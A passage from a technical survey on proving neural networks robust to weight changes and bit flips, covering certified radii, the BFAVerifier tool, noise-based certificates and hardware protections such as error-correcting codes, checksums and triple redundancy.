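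| Layer changed | MNIST, certified e | MNIST, attack | CIFAR-10, certified e | CIFAR-10, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (output) | 0.0083 | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 | 0.0007 | 0.056 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 | 0.00005 | 0.040 |
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 | 0.000004 | 0.036 |

Between layers 10 and 7, the certified radius falls by a factor of about 4,000 on MNIST and 7,000 on CIFAR-10, while the attack's changes shrink only by factors of about 2 and 4. The comparison is rough because the attack had to change the results for its target images without changing those for the other images, which takes more than the smallest possible change. Even so, the networks can hardly be thousands of times more fragile three layers further back. Most of the fall must come from the limits, which loosen each time the method carries them through another layer.

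When several layers are uncertain, Weng and colleagues switch to intervals for the later layers, as in the calculation with all six weights. They also used the radii to guide quantization, which stores weights at lower precision. Keeping the rounding errors within the typical certified radius improved the test accuracy of an eight-layer classifier of house numbers by around 10%.

### Limits in closed form

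A simpler calculation avoids the search for e. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) multiplies e by the sum of the values entering the uncertain layer, then by the maximum factor by which each later layer can amplify an error. For the example network's first layer, this gives e × 1.5 × (3 + 1) = 6e. The certified radius is 0.5/6 = 1/12, which is exact.

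If several layers are uncertain, the method adds up one such term for each. With a single output score, it certifies all six example weights against changes of up to about 0.065, slightly less than 1/15. It assumes both hidden values have grown, whereas the worst case needs a smaller h1.

In these calculations, every weight may move by e at once. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) instead limits the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For a single layer, it gives an exact formula for the smallest change that produces chosen output scores, provided that the later layers can be inverted near the current values. In the example network, the smallest change to the output weights that brings the score to zero has a size of 0.5 divided by √(0.5² + 1²), or about 0.45, and turns the weights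 3 and −1 into 2.8 and −1.4.

In a small five-layer network, the formula gave a smallest change of 0.42 for the first layer and about 0.10 for each of the last two. The first layer was the least sensitive, whereas Weng and colleagues had taken their radii as a sign that earlier layers are more vulnerable. The two analyses measure the size of a change differently, but the result is another reason to attribute most of the fall in those radii to the method.

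For changes in any number of layers, Evans and Tanner use a looser rule, under which the decision cannot change if the total change to the weights is less than the margin divided by (√2 × L). The margin is the correct class's lead over the runner-up, and L is the greatest rate at which the scores can change as the weights change. For one image and a ResNet-18, the margin was 2.55 and L was about 564, so the limit was about 0.0032.

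They checked the rule by pruning the network, which sets a share of the weights to zero. Pruning 10% of the weights changed them by a total of 0.0020 and left the decision the same. The decision first changed at 17%, with a total change of 0.091, nearly 30 times the rule's limit. Pruning is not the worst possible change, so an attacker could use up part of this safety margin. They also estimated L from the rate of change at the trained weights, but a strict certificate would need a proven upper bound on L for all weights within the radius.

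### From one input to new inputs

All these radii hold for one input at a time. A corrupted weight stays in place for every input that follows, so a manufacturer also needs to know how often such a fault could cause an error on inputs that nobody has tested. Tsai and colleagues derive a limit of this kind for changes in a single layer:

R ≤ R_n + (A + B)/γ + 3 × √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

R is the probability that, for a new input, some permitted weight change causes a wrong decision. R_n is the share of the n training examples whose margin is at most γ larger than the worst-case effect of the weight change. A measures how flexible the network is, as in ordinary learning theory, and B is the extra term for uncertain weights. The limit holds with probability 1 − δ if new inputs come from the same source as the training data.

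B grows in proportion to e and to a product over all the layers, so this limit is also looser for deeper networks. Tsai and colleagues therefore penalised large sums of weights during training. In a digit classifier with layers of 128, 64, 32 and 10 neurons, the penalty narrowed the measured gap between training and test accuracy when an attack changed the weights. They call their limit informative because it decreases as the training set grows, but a decreasing limit can still be above 100%, where it excludes no possible result.

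Other work bounds the effect of random noise in the weights rather than the effect of the worst possible change. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) uses such a bound to argue for training with strong noise, and supports this with experiments, including simulations of analogue chips. This is useful for designing a network, but it does not certify an individual decision.

### Why exact answers are harder for weights

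When only the inputs are uncertain, complete verifiers can replace a loose limit with the true one by splitting the problem into cases that are each linear. This approach fails when the weights are uncertain, because they multiply values that are themselves uncertain. In the calculation with all six example weights, the products contained terms in e², which happened to cancel. Such terms don't cancel in general, and the output becomes a polynomial in the unknown weights.

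Wurm (2026) proves in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that verification becomes fundamentally harder when the weights can vary. Deciding whether some permitted weights lead to an unsafe output is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution in real numbers. This is true even of networks without activation functions, which are easy to verify when the weights are fixed. The result also holds if the tolerances on the weights shrink as the network grows.

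The proof relies on stored weights that the network uses in two places. Convolutional networks reuse weights far more widely, applying the same ones across a whole image, so a single memory fault corrupts every use. Wurm leaves open whether the problem is equally hard when each weight is used only once and has its own limits.

Existing complete verifiers treat weights as constants. A developer can't make the weights unknowns in the same linear problem, because they would be multiplied by other unknowns. Practical tools instead use sound bounds on these products. If a weight w is at least a and a value h is at least b, then (w − a)(h − b) cannot be negative, so w × h is at least a × h + b × w − a × b, which is linear in w and h. The extensions of DeepPoly and CROWN to uncertain weights, by Zhang and colleagues and by Sosnin and colleagues, are also sound but incomplete.

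### Random bit errors

For random faults, a limit on the average error rate may be enough. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2020) studies chips that run at low voltage to save energy, which makes many memory cells unreliable. At a bit error rate of 1%, the paper's image classifier, which has 5.5 million 8-bit weights, has about 440,000 flipped bits.

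They draw l random patterns of bit errors, run n test images with each pattern, and record the average share of wrong answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average exceeds the measured one by less than

√(ln((n + 1)/δ)/n) × (√l + √n)/√l

The proof allows for the possibility that the patterns are unusually harmless for some of the images, and that the images are unusually easy. With 10,000 images, one million patterns and 99% confidence, the margin is 4.1 percentage points. With 100,000 images, it falls to 1.7 points. One network had a measured error of 7.2% at a bit error rate of 1%. If one million patterns gave that average on 10,000 images, the true error would be below 11.3% with 99% confidence.

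With 100 patterns instead of one million, the margin for 10,000 images would rise to 41 points. The bits within a pattern may depend on each other, as they do when faults run along a column of memory, but the patterns must be drawn independently from the distribution that occurs in service.

The formula works for a network of any depth because it treats the network as a black box and doesn't track errors through the layers. But it gives no information about any particular fault or input, and it can't establish very low error rates. Reducing the margin to one in 100,000 would take about 300 billion test images.

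### Which faults a uniform limit fits

Rounding changes every weight a little, so a single limit e can describe it. Suppose a designer stores the example network's weights as 8-bit integers, with a separate scale for each layer. The largest weight is 1 in the first layer and 3 in the second, so rounding to the nearest step moves no weight by more than about 0.012. This is well below 1/15, so the certificate covers it.

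Analogue chips store weights as physical quantities such as electrical resistance, which drift over time. If each weight may drift by a fraction r of its own value, the same calculation with different interval widths gives a lowest score of 0.5 − 8r + 3.5r², which stays positive up to a drift of about 6.4%.

Certified radii are smaller in deep networks. If the largest weight in a layer is 1, rounding to 8 bits changes weights by up to 0.004. In the ten-layer digit classifier, the certified radius for the output layer is 0.0083, which covers that change, but the radius for the layer before it is 0.0003, which is too small to cover it.

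When a weight is stored as a signed 8-bit integer, flipping its top bit changes it 128 times as much as flipping its lowest bit. Accordingly, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) found in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* that bit errors are far more severe than rounding errors. In the example network, flipping the top bit of the weight from x1 to h1 changes it from 1 to about −0.008, so h1 becomes zero and the score becomes −1.

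To cover that flip with a uniform limit, e would have to be about 1, and the lower limit on the score would drop to about −5. The same limit would apply to a flip in the lowest bit, which is harmless. It would also cover networks in which all six weights have moved by 1, which no single flip can produce.

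## Can it be proved that no small set of bit flips changes a decision?

One flipped bit can change an 8-bit weight to only eight new values, one for each bit. A proof can therefore check those values instead of every number within some distance of the weight. For a network with integer weights, it must show that no choice of up to k flips changes the decision on a given input, or on any input in a given region. The largest such k is the certified radius.

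### Sixteen flips in the example network

Suppose a designer stores the example network's output weights, 3 and −1, as 8-bit integers in units of 1/32. Computers usually write negative integers in two's complement, where the top bit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32 and so on down to 1. Multiplied by 1/32, the bits are worth −4, 2, 1, 1/2 and so on down to 1/32. The weight 3 is then 01100000 (2 + 1), and −1 is 11100000 (−4 + 2 + 1).

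For the input x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, the hidden values are 0.5 and 1, and the score is 0.5. Single flips have these effects:

| Flipped bit | 3 becomes | Score | −1 becomes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign bit | −1 | −1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| worth 2 | 1 | −0.5 | −3 | −1.5 |
| worth 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |
| worth 1/2 | 3.5 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 1 |
| worth 1/4 or less | 3.03 to 3.25 | 0.52 to 0.63 | −0.97 to −0.75 | 0.53 to 0.75 |

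Four of the 16 flips reverse the decision: the sign bit and the bit worth 2 in the weight 3, and the bits worth 2 and 1 in the weight −1. Flipping the bit worth 1 in the weight 3 produces a tie. The other 11 flips raise the score, which is harmless. One of these, the flip of the sign bit in −1, changes the score more than any other flip.

This decision therefore cannot be certified against even a single flip. For the input x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the score is 2.5, and only a flip of the sign bit of the weight 3 can reverse the decision. If the hardware protected that bit, the decision on this input would be safe against any single flip in the output weights.

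### How the number of combinations grows

There are 120 ways to flip two of 16 bits. For the first input, 48 of these pairs reverse the decision and two produce a tie. A computer can check 120 cases instantly, but the number of ways to flip k bits grows roughly as the k-th power of the total number of bits.

Zhang and colleagues keep the number manageable by assuming that all the flips hit one parameter, which is either a weight or one of the constants added in each layer. With K parameters of Q bits each, up to n flips in one parameter give K × [C(Q,1) + … + C(Q,n)] possible networks, where C(Q,i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of Q. For a digit classifier with 129,900 8-bit parameters, the assumption makes an enormous difference:

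| Number of flips | All in one parameter | Anywhere in the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 1 million |
| up to 2 | 4.7 million | 540 billion |
| up to 4 | 21 million | about 5 × 10^22 |

Their reason is that Rowhammer gives an attacker little control over where flips occur, and that flipping several chosen bits takes a long time and rarely works. This is reasonable for many attackers today, but their certificate for "four flips" does not cover two flips in two different weights.

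### How BFAVerifier works

The simplest way to get a certificate is to build every possible faulty network and run an ordinary verifier on each. BFAVerifier, the tool that Zhang and colleagues developed, instead treats all the flips in one parameter together:

1. The tool picks a parameter and finds the smallest ranges that contain every value it could take after up to n flips. Positive and negative values get separate ranges, because a range that spans zero leads to looser limits.
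2. It carries these ranges through the network, together with the ranges of the inputs, and computes limits on the scores.
3. If the correct class stays ahead throughout, no flip in this parameter can change the decision. Otherwise the tool cuts the range in half, shrinks each half to the values that flips can produce, and tries again, if necessary down to single values.
4. If a single value still fails, the parameter goes on a list of suspects.
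5. If the list is empty after the tool has gone through all parameters, the decision is certified. Otherwise an exact search examines the suspects.

The weight −1 in the example network shows how this saves work. After one flip it lies between −3 and −0.5, or is exactly 3. For the input x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the lowest score over the first range is 3 × 1 − 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the value 3 gives a higher score, so two calculations cover eight flips. The same method works for a region of inputs. If x1 and x2 may each move by up to 0.1, h1 is at least 0.8 and h2 at most 0.65, so the score is at least 3 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.65 = 0.45. The weight 3, however, becomes a suspect because flipping its sign bit reverses the decision.

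For the second step, the tool adapts DeepPoly's linear formulas to uncertain weights. Suppose a neuron's input y lies between −1 and 3, and the uncertain weight on its output lies between 1 and 2. DeepPoly then uses y as the lower limit on the ReLU output, so the limit can be as low as −1 even though the output is never negative. Multiplying that limit by every permitted weight would allow a product as low as −2. But since the true output is never negative, the smallest weight gives the smallest product. BFAVerifier therefore multiplies the lower limit only by 1, which keeps the product's lower limit at −1.

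The exact search is a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear conditions in which some unknowns must be 0 or 1. Each value that a flip could give a suspect gets a switch, and exactly one switch must be on. Further conditions describe the network and require a wrong class to win. The search can end in three ways:

- The solver proves that no input and flip meet all the conditions, which completes the certificate.
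- It finds an input and a flip that reverse the decision.
- It runs out of time, which leaves only the list of suspects.

Even an unfinished search is useful, because every parameter not on the list has been proved harmless for the inputs in question. A manufacturer could protect only the listed parameters, which in some networks are about 0.01% of the total. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use the tool to find the same weak points.

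An exact search is possible because each faulty weight can take only a few constant values, and linear conditions can express the choice among them. Linear conditions cannot do this for weights that vary continuously. The problem is still NP-complete. For networks with sigmoid or tanh activation functions, which are curved, the tool uses only the first stage and is therefore sound but incomplete.

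### What the tool has proved

Zhang and colleagues tested the tool on handwritten digits, with 20 images per network and a limit of one hour per question. They used only images on which the decision was already safe without flips. On 12 small networks, the tool answered all 2,160 questions, but many of the answers were negative. With 8-bit weights, one flip and no change to the image, the results were:

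| Hidden layers | Parameters | Certified images | Images with a harmful flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 10 neurons | 8,280 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 layers of 30 neurons | 26,620 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 layers of 50 neurons | 47,360 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 layers of 10 neurons | 8,500 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 layers of 30 neurons | 28,480 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 layers of 50 neurons | 52,460 | 0 | 20 |

In the last network, the first stage proved about 99.9% of the parameters harmless, but every image had at least one harmful flip. An engineer injecting faults at random would probably have needed hundreds of trials or more to find one.

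Two larger networks, with three or five layers of 100 neurons, did better. Across all settings, the tool certified 316 of 360 questions for the first and 296 of 360 for the second. It found harmful flips in ten cases for each and ran out of time on the rest. The results for 4-bit weights, with both networks combined, show what makes the problem harder. Pixel changes here are apparently in steps of 1/255:

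| Change allowed per pixel | Flips in one parameter | Certified | Harmful flip found | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | up to 4 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 steps | up to 4 | 39 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 steps | 1 | 32 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 steps | up to 4 | 22 | 2 | 16 |

Four flips can turn a 4-bit weight into any other 4-bit value, so for the 40 cases in the first row, no change to any single stored parameter can change the decision. The first stage took about 12 minutes per question on one GPU when the image was fixed, and about 34 minutes when the pixels could change.

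Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger networks appear more robust, although their network with five layers of 50 neurons is an exception. Bacellar and colleagues found the opposite in experiments with random flips. When each bit had a 1 in 100,000 chance of flipping, a digit classifier with 1,024 hidden neurons lost nearly 40% accuracy, while one with 64 remained robust. They used the same error rate per bit for both networks, so the wider one had more flips. They also used 32-bit floating-point weights, in which a single flip can do far more damage than in integer weights. A large integer network may well tolerate any one flip better than a small one and still fail more often in service.

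The tool did much worse on collision avoidance. Zhang and colleagues used 45 retrained networks with six layers of 50 neurons and checked whether each would still give the right advice throughout a class of encounters after bit flips. For example, a network must advise a weak left turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Of 165 checks, the tool certified 14, found harmful flips in 133 and ran out of time on 18. Every network failed the weak-left check with a single flip. Each check covers a wide range of distances and speeds, and a flip fails it by causing a wrong answer at just one combination of them. The tool proved that flips in 98% to 99.9% of the parameters were harmless, so protecting the rest might be enough.

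The certificates from Zhang and colleagues cover flips in weights and added constants, but not in the scales that convert each layer's integers back into fractions. Bacellar and colleagues point out that a flip in a scale distorts the whole layer. In a network with six sets of weights and 32-bit scales, the scales occupy only 192 bits. A developer could check the effect of flipping each of those bits separately with an ordinary verifier, since each flip produces a network with known weights.

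### Certificates based on random noise

Another approach is to flip bits at random on purpose and take a vote. The computer runs the network many times on the same input, flipping each weight bit with a small probability before each run, and chooses the class the network outputs most often. The certificate applies to the result of the vote, not to any single run.

Suppose the probability is 1%, so that a given bit is wrong in 1% of the runs before an attack and in 99% after an attacker flips it in memory. A class that won 99% of the runs before the attack might have lost every run in which that bit was wrong, so it could lose almost every run afterward. But a class that won more than 99.5% must have won more than half of the runs with that bit wrong, so it will still win the vote after the attack. The same argument applies to every bit, whatever the network's structure, so nobody has to track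 errors through the layers.

It is hard to show that a class wins so often. Showing it with 99.9% confidence for any one flip takes about 1,400 runs without a loss. To cover any two flips, the class has to win more than 99.995% of the runs, which takes about 140,000 runs without a loss to show. Each further flip multiplies the number of runs by about 100. Stronger noise would reduce that number but also make the network less accurate. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) shows this trade-off in an image classifier, where the noise can flip any of ten yes-or-no features of the picture instead of weight bits. With a 5% chance of flipping each feature, nearly all the votes agreed with the original labels. With a 30% chance, only 12.5% agreed for one network and 9% for another.

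Noise certificates more often use normally distributed noise, and *Position* (2025) gives the standard formula for their radius:

r = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p1 is a lower limit on how often the leading class wins, p2 is an upper limit on how often the runner-up wins, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) applies such noise to a language model's weights to limit how badly further training can degrade the model.

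The formula suits many small changes better than one large one. In the example network, flipping a sign bit changes a weight by 4. If the leading class won 99% of the runs and the runner-up 1%, the radius would be about 2.3σ, so covering the flip would require noise with σ of about 1.7 on every weight, which would swamp weights of 3 and −1.

### Networks made of lookup tables

Some networks store small lookup tables instead of numerical weights. Each node uses a few input bits, typically no more than six, to look up a one-bit entry in its table, and outputs that entry. A table with two inputs has four entries and can act as any two-input logic gate, such as AND or OR. Each output of the last layer is a vote for a class, and the network chooses the class with the most votes.

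A flipped table entry changes a node's output only when the node receives the matching address. A node with six inputs has 64 possible addresses, and the error in its output is only one bit. In a conventional network, a changed weight has an effect whenever the value it multiplies is not zero.

Bacellar and colleagues compared the two designs on image, speech and anomaly-detection tasks, using about 100 random fault patterns for each error rate. With one bit in 1,000 flipped, floating-point networks lost roughly 62% accuracy on average, while networks of lookup tables lost almost none. The lookup-table networks lost about 2% with 10% of the bits flipped and about 8% with 20% flipped. Conventional networks fell to chance accuracy at much lower error rates.

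Size accounts for part of the difference. For handwritten digits, the table network occupied 6 kilobytes and the 32-bit network 795 kilobytes, so an error rate of one in 1,000 bits causes about 49 flips in the first and 6,500 in the second. The smaller size helps against radiation, which hits a smaller memory less often, but not against an attacker who can make a fixed number of flips.

These results are averages over random faults, and Bacellar and colleagues give no limit for the worst case, but the design allows a simple one. In a network with a single layer, each flipped table entry changes at most one vote, so k flips cannot change the decision if the winner leads by more than k votes. In a network with two layers, an error in the output of a first-layer node can reach every second-layer node that uses it. If no output feeds more than six nodes, k flips change at most 6k votes, so a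 lead of 31 votes is enough to certify a decision against any five flips in the tables, without checking combinations of flips. The limit gets looser with every layer, and it does not cover faults in the wiring or in the circuit that counts the votes.

The main drawback is that nobody has yet shown that such networks can replace large image or language models. Bacellar and colleagues say replacing them would need further design advances, although hybrids that combine tables with conventional layers already exist.

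### Why large models remain out of reach

BFAVerifier has checked every parameter only in networks of up to about 130,000 parameters. Zhang and colleagues also ran its first stage on networks with up to 6.06 million parameters, but there they sampled 100 weights and up to 100 constants per layer, which is not enough to certify a network. The tool proved between 95% and 99% of the sampled parameters harmless, averaged over networks of all sizes. For 8-bit networks this took about 15 GPU hours, compared with 488 for checking each flip separately.

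The tool needs at least one calculation per parameter, and each calculation takes longer in a larger network. If the time per calculation grew only in proportion to the network's size, the total time would grow with the square of that size. For a single input on one GPU, twelve minutes for 120,000 parameters would then become about 70 days for the 11 million in a ResNet-18, and more than 1,500 years for a billion. Allowing flips in two different parameters also adds time. The network with 129,900 parameters has 8.4 billion pairs, which would take more than a year and a half per image at the same speed. Zhang and colleagues list grouping such pairs as an open problem.

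Deeper networks also have looser limits, which leaves more parameters for the exact search to check. In convolutional networks, the tool can treat the many uses of a stored weight as copies that all change together, which adds no combinations but loosens the limits further. Floating-point weights would need enormous ranges because of their exponent bits. Zhang and colleagues consider attacking or testing such networks more practical than trying to verify them.

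If flipping one bit reverses a decision, no sound method, however fast, can certify that decision against single flips. *Rotated Robustness* (2026), which tests a defence against bit-flip attacks on large language models, refers to a verified single point of failure in 8-bit weights. The hardware or software has to protect such a bit before the decision can be certified, for example with an error-correcting code like the one *SANAI* embeds in a network's weights.

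## Which built-in protections against faults come with a guarantee?

Error-correcting memory, checksums and duplicate hardware are guaranteed to handle every fault in a stated set, for any network and any input. Special training, run-time monitors and limits on activation values mostly lack such a guarantee. They reduce the damage in experiments, but an untested fault may still get through.

### Error-correcting memory

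An error-correcting code stores check bits along with the data. The example network's weight 3, stored as 01100000, shows how a small code works. Its top four bits are a = 0, b = 1, c = 1 and d = 0, and flipping a or b reverses the decision for the input x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5. The designer adds three check bits, each chosen to give its group an even number of ones:

- Group 1 is a, b, d and a check bit of 1.
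- Group 2 is a, c, d and a check bit of 1.
- Group 3 is b, c, d and a check bit of 0.

If the sign bit a flips, groups 1 and 2 each have an odd number of ones. Only a belongs to both of these groups but not to group 3, so the memory flips it back. Flipping any one of the seven bits makes a different set of groups odd, so the code corrects any single flip.

This correction fails when two bits flip. If a and b both flip, groups 2 and 3 become odd, which is the same pattern that a flip in c produces. The memory then flips c by mistake, and the weight becomes −4 instead of the −3 that the two flips alone would have caused. An eighth bit that makes the total number of ones even prevents this, because two flips leave the total even while some groups are odd. The memory can then report an error it cannot correct, although three flips can still look like a single flip.

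Computer memory often uses a larger version of this code, with 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data. Stronger codes need more check bits. In the widely used BCH family, correcting t flips in a 127-bit word takes up to 7t check bits.

An error-correcting code also shrinks the set of faults that a proof has to cover. If every word in memory has single-error correction, one flipped bit in a word never reaches the network, so the proof only has to cover larger faults.

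### Codes hidden in the weights

*SANAI* stores its check bits in the lowest bits of less sensitive layers, where small changes hardly matter, so they need no extra memory. They protect the top bits of the most sensitive layers. In the version for language models, each codeword covers the top four bits of 12 weights and can correct 12 errors. An attack that flips only sign bits causes at most 12 errors per codeword, so as long as the check bits are intact, the code is guaranteed to correct all the errors, even if the attack hits every protected weight.

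The accuracy figures are measurements. With 12% of the bits flipped, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 was 93.1% accurate, compared with 95.1% without faults. But those errors hit only the protected layers, which held about 19% of the weights. When errors also hit the layers carrying the check bits, accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 10.8% for an unprotected network.

After an attack that flipped 500 chosen bits, the same network kept 94.9% accuracy with the code, while an unprotected copy fell to 10.1%. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, the code corrected every codeword, but accuracy stayed at 1.5% because the attack had also corrupted the 90% of weights without protection. The guarantee therefore covers only the protected bits and does not extend to the network's decision.

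A small circuit can check the weights as the processor loads them. It detects any single bit flip and leaves the repair to software. A version that corrected errors itself got 44% to 47% of the blocks wrong that contained more errors than its error-correcting code could handle.

### Checksums on matrix multiplication

Memory codes do not help when a processor gets a wrong result from correct numbers. Most of a network's work is matrix multiplication, for which there is a cheap check. Suppose the rows of A are two inputs and the columns of B are the weights of two neurons:

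- A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4).
- B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

Their product C, with its sums, is:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| Input 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 |
| Column sum | 62 | 72 | |

The processor can also calculate these sums without using C. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. The columns of A add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying these by B gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72.

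If a fault turns 22 into 30, the sums of the first row and the second column are both 8 too high. The error must lie where they cross, and subtracting 8 repairs it. In exact arithmetic, the check detects any error affecting up to three entries. It can miss four wrong entries if every sum stays the same, for example when two opposite corners of a rectangle are 8 too high and the other two are 8 too low. The check does not detect a weight that was already wrong when the processor read it, because both calculations use the same wrong weight.

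Networks that calculate with integers get this guarantee in full. Floating-point numbers have to be rounded, and the two calculations round differently. The bfloat16 format, for instance, stores 257 as 256, so the sums can disagree even when nothing has failed. The designer therefore has to ignore differences below a threshold, including any that faults cause.

The classical formula for the threshold does not work for the large bfloat16 matrices in language models. In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) instead measured about 80 million differences in fault-free calculations and set a threshold meant to give one false alarm per million multiplications. This threshold caught 76% of single flips in exponent bits and none of 600 flips in the lowest fraction bits. In *V-ABFT*, Gao, Hua and Chen (2026) report catching every flip in the top five exponent bits, with no false alarms and an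 average slowdown of 12%. They also found that checking a result before the processor rounds it to 16 bits allows a threshold about 1,000 times smaller.

Real faults may be harder to catch than simulated ones. Khosla cites tests by Ma and colleagues (2025) in which checksums missed the corruption on 14 of 15 faulty production machines. Ma and colleagues attributed the misses to errors small enough to be mistaken for rounding error.

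A missed error can still be harmless, and this can sometimes be proved. If only one entry is wrong, the threshold limits the size of a missed error, apart from rounding. In the example network, an error of up to t in h1 changes the score by at most 3t, so any threshold below 1/6 is safe for a score of 0.5.

Checksums also slow down language models by adding memory traffic. Huang and colleagues therefore protected only selected layers, which recovered most of the lost accuracy with a fraction of the overhead but limited the guarantee to those layers.

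### Three copies and a vote

Triple modular redundancy runs three copies of a system and takes the majority result. The result is correct as long as two copies and the voter work (Balasubramanian and Mastorakis, 2016, *Power, Delay and Area Comparisons of Majority Voters relevant to TMR Architectures*). The guarantee covers memory, calculation and control logic, but requires roughly three times the hardware and energy. With only two copies, a system can detect a disagreement but can't determine which copy is right.

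If three copies of a network each fail independently in one run out of 1,000, two or more fail together in about three runs out of a million. This estimate leaves out flaws that all the copies share. If the network misreads one image in 10,000, all three copies misread it, and the system fails more than 30 times as often as estimated. The copies also share any backdoor and any weight that was corrupted before copying. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) points out that comparing identical networks only confirms that the calculation was carried out correctly.

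Designers can make the redundant copies different from one another. The Boeing 777's flight computers, for example, use different processors and compilers, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* (2026). Using different networks may avoid some shared mistakes, but nothing guarantees that their mistakes are independent. The networks can also disagree when no hardware has failed, and the system then needs a safe response.

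The survey also describes a tool that triplicates only a network's most sensitive channels. This saves hardware, but faults elsewhere go to no vote.

### Limits on activation values

A flipped exponent bit can produce an enormous value, so many designers cap each layer's output, usually at the largest value the layer produced on a sample of training data.

Such a cap can turn a useless bound into a certificate. If both inputs of the example network lie between 0 and 1, h2 exceeds 1.5 only if there is a fault, so a cap of 1.5 changes nothing in normal operation. For x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, h1 is 1 and the score is 2.5. A fault in the weights leading to h2 could make the score hugely negative without the cap, but the cap keeps it at or above 3 × 1 − 1.5 = 1.5 whatever happens to those weights. The cap doesn't help against a fault that reduces h1 to zero, because zero is a permitted value.

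A cap tightens a bound only if it acts between the fault and the output and is lower than the value the fault could otherwise produce. Bounded activation functions have a similar effect. Bacellar and colleagues show that sigmoid and tanh limit the error caused by a huge value, whereas ReLU passes it on.

Caps can also make an exact proof slower, because a capped ReLU has three linear pieces instead of two. The worst-case formula in *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) gives up to 3^10 = 59,049 cases for ten neurons that might each be on any piece, compared with 2^10 = 1,024 without caps. The search may still be shorter overall if the cap narrows the ranges enough to determine which piece some neurons in later layers are on.

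In 8-bit networks the usual caps do little, because the number format already limits every value. Abumandour and colleagues added Ranger, a published version of these caps, to six networks and repeated their bit-flip attack, which succeeded as often as before. In 91% of the layers, Ranger's limits were the ends of the 8-bit range. Stricter limits for each channel reduced the attack's success rate on one network from 89.8% to 66.5%, but the attack still succeeded at least 96.8% of the time on the other five.

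*RangeGuard* (2026) proposes a compromise between value caps and error-correcting codes that corrects a corrupted value approximately, with a bounded error. A proof could use that bound as the maximum change in a weight.

### Training for fault tolerance

In fault-aware training, developers simulate faults while the network learns, so that it depends less on any single weight. Rahaman and Bhunia instead train the network to reduce the damage a bit flip can do. In 8-bit storage, the largest weight in a layer determines how much a sign-bit flip changes any weight in that layer, so their training penalises unusually large weights. It also penalises high sensitivity in the most sensitive 1% of weights.

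Ten additional rounds of training reduced the number of highly sensitive weights in nine image classifiers by a factor of 5 to 13 and lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point. However, 50 to 100 chosen bit flips still reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained this way to chance when no code protected its weights. When a code protected the most sensitive 1% of weights, the network kept about 94% accuracy after 300 flips in all three training runs, and after 500 in two of them. An ordinarily trained network with the same code failed by 200 flips.

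They also found that the sensitivity estimate can be misleading. A strong penalty on sensitivity, used alone, cut the estimated number of highly sensitive weights by about two-thirds, but real flips in the worst weights did as much damage as before.

### Monitors and self-repair

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) uses hardware counters to record statistics for each layer, such as the share of values near zero, and a small classifier to detect abnormal patterns in them. The classifier detected 95% to 98% of exponent flips, but only 70% to 75% of flips in fraction bits, which usually do less harm. With one random flip in the network, the detection rate was 91.3% and the false-alarm rate was 4.2%. If that false-alarm rate applied to every image, a camera taking ten images a second would raise about 25 false alarms a minute.

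The detection figures come from a larger classifier running in software, while the hardware overhead is for a smaller one on the chip. Repair resets suspicious weights to the layer's average, but its results are also hard to interpret because two tables give different accuracies after repair, 94.1% and 46.9%, for what appears to be the same attack on a ResNet-18.

In *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, Ma and Bloom (2026) train networks so that each row of weights roughly follows a smooth pattern. During operation, the software reconstructs each row from that pattern and replaces weights that deviate too far. On six prediction tasks, this roughly doubled the number of bit flips a network could accumulate before its error rose by 5%, while the standard memory code increased that number by a factor of 1.62. The method's advantage was greatest when flips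 came in large numbers and in bursts, but the memory code did better at low fault rates.

The repair is approximate, and on one task the network's error was 11.8% higher even without faults. Ma and Bloom calculate that an aircraft computer would accumulate far too few bit flips in 10,000 hours to justify the method, but they base this on average error rather than on single harmful flips.

### Tests against attackers who know the defence

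A defence that works against random faults may fail against someone who has studied it. The newest defences differ in how far their tests went:

| Defence | Random faults | Attackers | Attackers who know the defence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SANAI* | yes | yes | yes | 0.41% more chip area for the checking circuit |
| Rahaman and Bhunia, training plus code | yes | yes | yes, with an idealised code | ten rounds of training, about 1% of weight bits |
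| Rahaman and colleagues, monitor | yes | yes | yes | about 10% more time, under 4% area, under 3% energy |
| Ma and Bloom, self-repair | yes, simulated | no | no | 2 to 2.5 times the calculations |
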